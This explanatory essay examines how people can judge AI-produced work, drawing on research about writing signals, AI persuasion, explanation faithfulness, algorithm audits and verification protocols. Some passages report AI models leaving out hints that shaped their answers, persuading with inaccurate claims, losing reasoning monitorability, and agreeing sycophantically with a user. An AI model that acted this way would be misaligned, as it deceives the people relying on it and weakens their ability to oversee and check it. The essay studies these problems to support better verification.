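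Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, half of them sound. If 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones are well written, she has 40 well-written sound papers and 10 well-written unsound ones. A well-written paper therefore has an 80% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for papers overall. Now suppose people use AI to write the unsound papers, and 80% of those are well written too. She then has 40 well-written papers of each kind, so a well-written paper has only a 50% chance of being sound. The chance is the same for a badly written paper, so if she still rejects those, she loses 10 sound papers without raising the share of sound papers among the rest.

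In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He worries that mathematicians will accept wrong proofs because they look rigorous. He proposes making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language that a proof assistant can check.

Good writing can stop being evidence of sound work without the work getting worse. If AI also helped scientists avoid mistakes, so that 90% of papers were sound, the editor could learn nothing from good writing and would still be right to trust most papers. Judging papers by their writing was also unfair to people writing in a second language. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million scientific abstracts and found a sharp rise in complex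 vocabulary in 2024, especially among scholars outside the English-speaking world. Some of the newly polished papers probably report sound work that would once have read badly. But if every sound paper in the example were well written, along with 80% of the unsound ones, good writing would raise the chance that a paper is sound only from 50% to 56%.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They identified AI-assisted preprints by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing the words it used with the words people had used. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints posted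 since 2023, they also checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, whose writing was more complex on average. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

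Long words and long sentences are a poor measure of good writing, and many editors would call them faults. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on reviewers who may have admired complex prose by people and disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot. The detection method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. If those authors are also more careful, the papers it catches will be worse than AI-assisted papers in general. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that AI caused the reversal, and their data predate the more capable models of the past two years. They have good evidence that one of the reviewers' shortcuts stopped working, but weaker evidence that AI-assisted research is worse.

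Reviewers also have more to read. Depending on the archive, authors who started using AI posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would undo some of the help AI gives outsiders.

### Job applications on a freelancing website

An employer who hires someone because of a well-written application later finds out whether that person can do the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025) used such outcomes in *Making Talk Cheap* to test whether good applications still come from good workers. They studied about 61,000 small programming jobs on Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal.

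The researchers had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read the job description and replied to it rather than pasting in standard text. They could also tell how long most applicants had spent, because the website records when people open a job description and when they apply. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

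| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among people hired | +1.7 percentage points | About zero |

In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old average. Among these, the ones that had taken longer scored slightly lower. Time spent still predicted whether a worker would do the job well, but employers can't see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal. The scores were more spread out than before, but the differences between proposals no longer showed who would do good work.

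Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for workers who were hired, and they had far fewer of these in the later period (1,659, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one). Even so, the later estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. In their simulation of a market where employers learn nothing from proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market was less extreme, because employers still paid some attention to proposals.

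*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website with a simpler measure, the overlap between the important words in a proposal and those in the job description. After the writing tool appeared, the correlation between this overlap and the chance that an employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced employers. The correlation between the chance of contact and the applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the website, rose by 22%. Employers apparently noticed the change and moved to a signal that is harder to fake.

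The employers Cui and colleagues studied were using track records, which Goldman also recommended. This may explain why the study found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, or in what employers paid, though Cui and colleagues call this result preliminary. Newcomers have no track record, so they are likely to lose the most when employers stop trusting what applicants write.

### More facts than a listener can check

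People also judge speakers by how many relevant facts they can cite. Someone who can answer every objection with a date, a figure and an example has usually studied the subject. An AI can do this on any subject, arguing either side, in less than a second.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment,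 AI raised the average donation to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

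The researchers also measured accuracy, using an automated system that extracted each claim and checked it against the web. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a speaker had lied or made things up when a larger share of the speaker's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In earlier experiments with 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

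These experiments don't measure false acceptance directly, because a listener who changes her mind about a policy can't be called wrong. They do show that a listener's impression is a poor test of whether factual claims are true. Checking the claims is possible but slow. If each one took three minutes to look up, a listener would need almost two hours to check the 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation.

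The effects were also limited. Just under half (48%) of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

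An explanation could protect people from wrong advice, since a reader may notice a bad step. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this before chatbots became common, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People were more likely to accept the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them prepared chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

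People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Anyone can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but readers may get few chances to do so. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and Wen and colleagues found that training on a flawed reward removed the contradictions from a model's arguments.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes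 before it answers. The shares of wrong answers accepted follow from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
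| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but only two points more of the wrong ones, so their judgements were more accurate. People who saw arguments on both sides were just as accurate and accepted the fewest wrong answers, which fits the findings about debate.

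Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that no explanation helped much. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the answer. In one of its examples, an AI tells a person that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can catch the AI's mistakes this way even if it is worse at mazes than she is.

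Most explanations in earlier experiments instead showed what had influenced the AI's answer. An AI that judged whether a hotel review was fake, for instance, might highlight the words that mattered most to its judgment. A reader who sees "amazing" and "luxury" highlighted learns something about how the AI works, but can't tell from this whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the AI's explanation allowed people to verify its answer. The explanation did so in five tests, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

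The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and someone else might sort differently. An explanation may also help people check one answer but not its opposite. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there might still be another way through. If the AI says there is *no* way through, it can't draw anything that settles the question as quickly.

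Their argument explains why sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but explanations alone did not. A reader can open a source and check whether it supports the answer, but an explanation that only restates the answer at greater length gives her nothing to check.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reasoning trace may not show how the AI reached its answer, though readers often assume it does. Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the real reasons. Many users are even further from those reasons because, according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what appears to be a summary instead of the trace itself.

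Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting a reason for it to change its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. They ask again with a hint that an expert favours C, and the model answers C. Because the hint changed the answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2025 Anthropic ran tests of this kind on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On average, both mentioned the hint in fewer than half of the cases where they had used it.

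A model can use a hint like this without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Written reasoning may therefore be more reliable for a long calculation than for a quick judgement.

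That could change as models improve and need to write down less. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that observers were less able to tell from its written reasoning what it was doing. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product. But a statement about the model in general can't show whether the reasoning behind any particular answer is faithful.

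People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had made any difference.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used a conjuring trick to hand each person the photograph they had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch. They explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

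These experiments can't show whether people or AI systems misreport more often, because the tasks are so different. But researchers can detect misreporting more easily in an AI, by rerunning the same question with and without the hint. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not how much it influenced any one of them.

### Checking reasons that may not be the real ones

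An unfaithful explanation can still prove that an answer is right. If an AI says that 221 is not prime because 13 × 17 = 221, a reader can check the multiplication. The proof holds even if the AI had memorised that 221 isn't prime and worked out the factors afterwards. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation helps someone accept or reject a single answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses the word "faithfulness" for whether the reasoning supports the answer, which is closer to what this reader needs.

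The reader must be able to carry out the checks, and the AI must not be able to choose which ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule contains any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements, such as when each speaker is available, and it breaks one. If the organiser checks 25 requirements at random, she has a 50% chance of finding the conflict, however well the AI defends the schedule, but she may have no chance if she checks only the ones the AI suggests.

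More checks also give her more chances to make a mistake of her own. Suppose she wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks and rejects the schedule as soon as she sees one. She would then reject a perfect schedule 22% of the time with 25 checks and about 40% with 50. She can avoid most of these false rejections by looking again whenever a check fails.

An explanation based on several considerations is harder to check, because all of its reasons can be true and still not be enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a doctor tells an AI that she thinks a mole is harmless and asks for its opinion. The AI agrees, citing the mole's even colour and smooth edge. She can confirm both by looking, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the AI ignored something else, such as how fast the mole has grown.

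She may also give too much weight to the AI's agreement. If it agreed because she had said the mole was harmless, it would have agreed whether or not that was true, and by Goldman's reasoning its agreement adds no evidence. Its explanation may leave out her influence, as the models in Anthropic's tests often left out the hint. She would learn more by asking again in a new conversation without giving her opinion.

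Faithfulness matters most when the question is about the reasons themselves. If a bank's AI refuses a woman a loan, the bank may be able to give her a good argument for the decision. She can check every fact in that argument and still not know whether the AI refused her because of where she lives.

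## Decisions: auditing an algorithm and questioning a person

When a bank refuses a woman a loan, nobody can look up whether the decision was right. Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about the rules, such as whether the bank should count a career break against her.

Outcomes help only partly, because the bank sees them only for the people it lends to. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 600, and 570 of those repay. If 300 of the 400 people it refused would also have repaid, the bank turned away 34% of the reliable borrowers (300 of 870). If only 100 of them would have repaid, it turned away 15% (100 of 670). The bank's records are the same in both cases. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, but it would lose money on some of them.

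The woman also has a claim to the bank's reasons, which she needs to correct a mistake in her file or to argue that a rule is unfair. Even if the bank is usually right about who will repay, its accuracy doesn't give her those reasons.

### Changing one detail of an application

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. When someone sues an employer for discrimination, it is usually hard to establish why the employer rejected her. A manager may lie about his motives or not know them, and nobody can replay his decision with a different applicant. The builders of an algorithm, however, have to choose the outcome it will predict, the facts about each applicant it will use, and the past cases it will learn from. If the company keeps the records, an investigator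 can examine all these choices. She can also run altered applications through the finished algorithm to see whether the result changes.

Suppose the bank's algorithm gives the woman a score of 585, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. An auditor runs her application again, changing one detail at a time.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | Refuse |
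| Male instead of female | 585 | Refuse |
| An address in a richer district | 612 | Lend |
| No two-year career break | 604 | Lend |

The auditor now knows that the algorithm would also have refused an otherwise identical application from a man, and that it would have given the woman the loan if she had had a different address or no career break. Questioning a loan officer could not establish this, because he can only guess what he would have done. The result covers only one application, so the auditor should repeat the test on thousands of others in case the applicant's sex matters for some of them.

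Even if switching the recorded sex never changes a score, the algorithm may still put women at a disadvantage. The career break lowered this applicant's score by 19 points. If it lowers everyone's score by that much, and 40% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have had one, women lose 7.6 points on average and men lose about 1. Switching the recorded sex can't reveal this gap, because the auditor leaves the break in place. Deleting sex from the data wouldn't close the gap either. An address can stand in for ethnic origin in the same way.

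The auditor has to compare whole groups of applicants to find such gaps. Someone must then decide whether career breaks predict missed payments well enough to justify counting them. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that an algorithm can inherit past discrimination from its data, and they say the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms is the people who build them.

Researchers can also run a version of this test on people. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that they had answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among White Americans got about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among Black Americans. The experiment was strong evidence about employers as a group, but not about why any one of them ignored a particular applicant.

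### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known audit of an algorithm found a bias that a test changing only one attribute would have missed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. The software covers 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

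The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The records included the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later illnesses and costs. If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally sick, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

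The algorithm accurately predicted how much a patient's care would cost. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

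The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so an auditor who changed a patient's race would have seen no effect. Someone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate. The researchers found the problem only because they compared the scores with illness, which the algorithm wasn't designed to predict. They could do this because hospitals record illnesses whether or not a patient gets extra help. A bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

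The study is good evidence that an audit can find a serious error, trace its cause and test a correction. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because few researchers get a commercial algorithm's scores and inputs together with the outcomes. Mullainathan worked on both this study and, with Kleinberg, the legal argument, so they aren't two independent views.

### When only one side can inspect the computer

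Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, reported losses at local branches that had never happened. Prosecutors used its figures as evidence against the sub-postmasters who ran those branches. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of cases at over 900. According to Computer Weekly, the criminal courts presumed the figures were accurate. A High Court case later established that Horizon's errors had caused phantom losses, and courts and Parliament have since overturned hundreds of convictions.

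Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, traces the current rule to an Act of 1999. Before that, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working properly. A defendant can now shift the burden back to the prosecution by showing that the software may have been faulty, according to *Call for evidence* from EWI, an institute for expert witnesses.

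The sub-postmasters could seldom do this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have revealed the faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of algorithms in criminal justice, told the government that this burden was unmanageable for defendants. The courts could question the sub-postmasters freely, but when many of them truthfully said they had taken nothing, the courts accepted the computer evidence over their testimony.

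A computer can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system. Each year ten sub-postmasters steal, and the system detects all of them, but it also reports false losses at 20 other branches. Its results are correct for 99.8% of branches, yet 20 of the 30 people it implicates are innocent, and a court that presumes the system is correct will tend to convict them.

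In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the government's website still listed no outcome. The reform under discussion would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records.

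Horizon was conventional software rather than AI. People wrote its rules, so an expert with access could trace a phantom loss to a particular fault. A machine-learning system may have no faulty line of code to find. PROBabLE Futures adds that some systems keep learning while in use. The version that an expert examines may then differ from the one that produced the evidence. The Horizon case is strong evidence of what happens when a court trusts a system that the accused can't inspect, though it can't show how often AI systems make mistakes. Logs and reruns would have helped the sub-postmasters only if they had been allowed to use them.

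### Language models and the wording of the question

An ordinary credit-scoring algorithm gives the same application the same score every time. A language model may approve an applicant in one run and reject her in the next, so an auditor has to compare results over many runs, as the labour ministry did with its forecasts. Runs are easy to repeat, so the auditor can usually handle this kind of randomness.

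Answers that depend on the wording of the request are harder to deal with. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how language models choose job candidates for interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

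Changing one attribute revealed the bias in this study, so the method can work on language models. But an auditor who used only the short, artificial request would have approved the same models. Newer models have since replaced the ones Karvonen and Marks tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the size of the gap is poor evidence about current systems. Auditors still face the same difficulty, because an audit covers a model together with the instructions it receives.

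Someone auditing a bank that uses a language model would therefore need the bank's instructions, the same version of the model and a large sample of realistic applications. They would also have to change more than the applicants' names, since the model might infer an applicant's background from a school or a sports club. Even a thorough audit could go out of date as soon as the bank rewrote its instructions.

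### Whether people and algorithms should meet the same standard

Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't fully explain how they reached a decision, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan worry that people are holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, and suggest that people may overestimate how transparent they can be to each other.

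In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide. The experiments help explain why people treat algorithms differently, but they don't show whether the difference is justified.

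Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument of Zerilli and his co-authors in two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill rejects the second premise. One possible reason to reject it is that matching an existing standard doesn't show that the standard is good enough. For example, if electric cars were no more dangerous to pedestrians than petrol cars, it could still be reasonable to ask their makers for better brakes, particularly if those were cheap to fit.

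*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) goes further, giving two arguments for a double standard and describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

One reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard is scale. A prejudiced loan officer might decide 500 applications a year, while a bank's algorithm might decide 500,000 and make the same mistake in all the similar ones. Another reason is that an auditor can easily rerun an algorithm's decision but can't rerun a loan officer's.

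Zerilli and his co-authors still have a point that demanding too much of algorithms can leave people worse off. Suppose a regulator bans an algorithm because nobody can explain every score, and the bank goes back to loan officers. Applicants will then face decisions that are no easier to explain, much harder to test and possibly less accurate.

It seems fair to expect any decision-maker to allow whatever checks are possible with reasonable effort, and part of this dispute disappears under that standard. The same standard requires more of a bank's algorithm than of its staff, because more checks on the algorithm are possible. It doesn't require an explanation of every weight in the model, which nobody could use anyway.

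### What a refused customer can demand

European law has so far concentrated on explanations. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

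The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, the company must explain the procedure and principles behind the "actual" result. A general description of credit scoring is therefore not enough. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, explains that the company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

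The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that handing over the algorithm would not be an adequate explanation in any case. It suggests that the company could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the same kind of information as in the auditor's table. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan without the career break can check whether the bank recorded the break correctly and argue that it shouldn't matter. But the company runs the test and could leave out a result that would embarrass it, such as the effect of a richer address.

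Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when an official makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made by machine alone. If another EU law already gives her the same right, she has to use that law instead.

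It is less clear when she can start using Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A law passed that summer postponed some parts of the Act, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those rules will apply only from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, lists credit assessment among these uses. Article 86 therefore already applies, but a bank could argue that no credit-scoring system officially counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

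The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its present system might therefore never owe customers an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals.

Neither right lets a customer run the algorithm herself. BEUC wants people to be able to ask for an explanation and complain to a regulator if the explanation suggests the company has broken the law. A regulator may be able to do more than the customer. The EU's AI Office, for example, can now order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises, including many that companies have built on their own general-purpose models. With that access, its staff could change the address on her application.

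## How an evaluator can tell a sound claim from a persuasive one

A regulator can test whether an address affects the score from a bank's algorithm by rerunning it with a different address, without having to decide whether the bank's explanation was honest. Zhang and colleagues build a general theory around checks of this kind. They hold that an evaluator should accept an AI's claim only after it has passed checks that a false claim would probably have failed, whatever the AI said in its defence.

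On this view, an evaluator has to check a claim even if the work behind it is open to inspection and makes a good impression. A complete log may help her see where to look, and a clear explanation may help her understand what she finds. Fok and Weld had already argued that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the answer. Zhang and colleagues add a way to work out how many checks are enough.

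### A limit on each kind of error

Their theory adapts interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding. The procedure has *soundness* if it limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false statement, whatever the prover says. It has *completeness* if the verifier has at least some minimum chance of accepting a true statement from an honest prover.

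The classical theory treats the verifier as a program that never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues allow for a human verifier who sometimes misreads a record and an honest AI that sometimes gives an inadequate answer.

In their protocol, the claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout. Before the review starts, the evaluator chooses the highest chance she can tolerate of accepting a false claim, say 5%, and the number of rounds she has time for. In each round she asks for a detail, the AI supplies it, and she checks it. If a check fails, she rejects the claim at once. If it passes, her running score goes up, and she accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim, even though she hasn't shown it to be false. She may also ask the AI to clarify something, but its answer adds nothing to the score.

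The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each time the claim passes a check. The multiplier is larger when a false claim is less likely to pass. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing, a pass doubles the score. If it has at most an 80% chance, a pass multiplies the score by only 1.25. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the evaluator accepts a claim only when its score reaches 20.

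A gambling example shows why this works. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets all his money on each toss of a fair coin, either doubling it or losing it. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however he decides when to stop. An AI defending a false claim is in the same position, because it can choose what to say after each round but can't improve its odds on the next check.

Zhang and colleagues' soundness theorem shows that an evaluator who follows the rules accepts a false claim with at most the probability she chose, however the AI adapts its answers. Their completeness theorem shows that, if the AI is honest and there are enough rounds to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with at least a certain probability. That probability is the product, over all the rounds needed, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the chance that the evaluator carries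 out the check correctly.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and outputs C as the product. Each of the million entries in C takes 1,000 multiplications, so repeating the work would take a billion. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. The evaluator tosses a coin 1,000 times and records the results as a list of 1s and 0s. She multiplies B by this list and then A by the result. She also multiplies C by the original list. If C is right, the two answers match. One round of the test takes about three million multiplications.

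For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI writes 13 instead of 12. If the coins give (0, 1), multiplying by B gives (0, 3), and multiplying that by A gives (6, 12). The AI's matrix gives (6, 13), so the evaluator has caught the mistake. If the coins give (1, 0), both routes give (4, 10), because the column that contains the mistake is multiplied by 0. Only two of the four possible results, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the mistake.

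A wrong product of any size passes at most half the time. Suppose the evaluator has tossed every coin except the one for a column that contains a mistake. The last toss determines whether she adds that mistake to her total. Depending on the other mistakes, her total may come out right for one result of the toss, but not for both.

Five rounds therefore let a wrong product through at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. The evaluator must toss the coins after the AI has committed to an answer. If the AI could predict that she would use (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column without being caught.

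She may also make mistakes. Suppose she carries out 98% of rounds correctly. To be safe, she assumes that whenever she makes a mistake, a wrong product passes and a right one fails. This raises a wrong product's chance of passing a round from 50% to 51%. The table shows the results if the AI always supplies what she asks for.

| Rounds passed | Score | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
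|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 51.0% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 13.3% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 14.8 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 29.0 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 56.8 | 1.8% | 88.6% |

If she wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones, she has to use exactly five rounds. With four she would accept too many wrong products, and with six she would reject too many right ones. If she made fewer slips, for instance by using a better calculator, other numbers of rounds could also meet both limits.

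She could also repeat the whole multiplication, which would catch every mistake if she did it perfectly. For matrices with 20 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person repeats the multiplication correctly about 94% of the time, so up to 6% of wrong products might get through, compared with about 3% after five rounds of Freivalds' test. But when they assume that the multiplication is less tiring, repeating it meets both of their targets too. Several easy checks are better than one hard check only if each is easier by enough to make up for having to do more of them.

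The 5% limit applies to a single review, so an AI that keeps submitting wrong products will probably get one accepted eventually. An evaluator who expects 20 attempts could limit each one to a 0.25% chance of being wrongly accepted, which would take nine rounds. But she might then reject up to 17% of right products.

### A mistake in one place

Zhang and colleagues also apply their theory to their conference schedule example. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one. The evaluator checks requirements at random, with repeats allowed. Each check has a 95% chance of missing the broken requirement, so she needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding it (0.95^59 is just under 5%). She would do better to check all 20 once, which is certain to find it if she makes no mistakes.

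The method becomes unworkable for longer lists. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements, an evaluator who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passes to keep false acceptance below 5%, but they allow her only 20.

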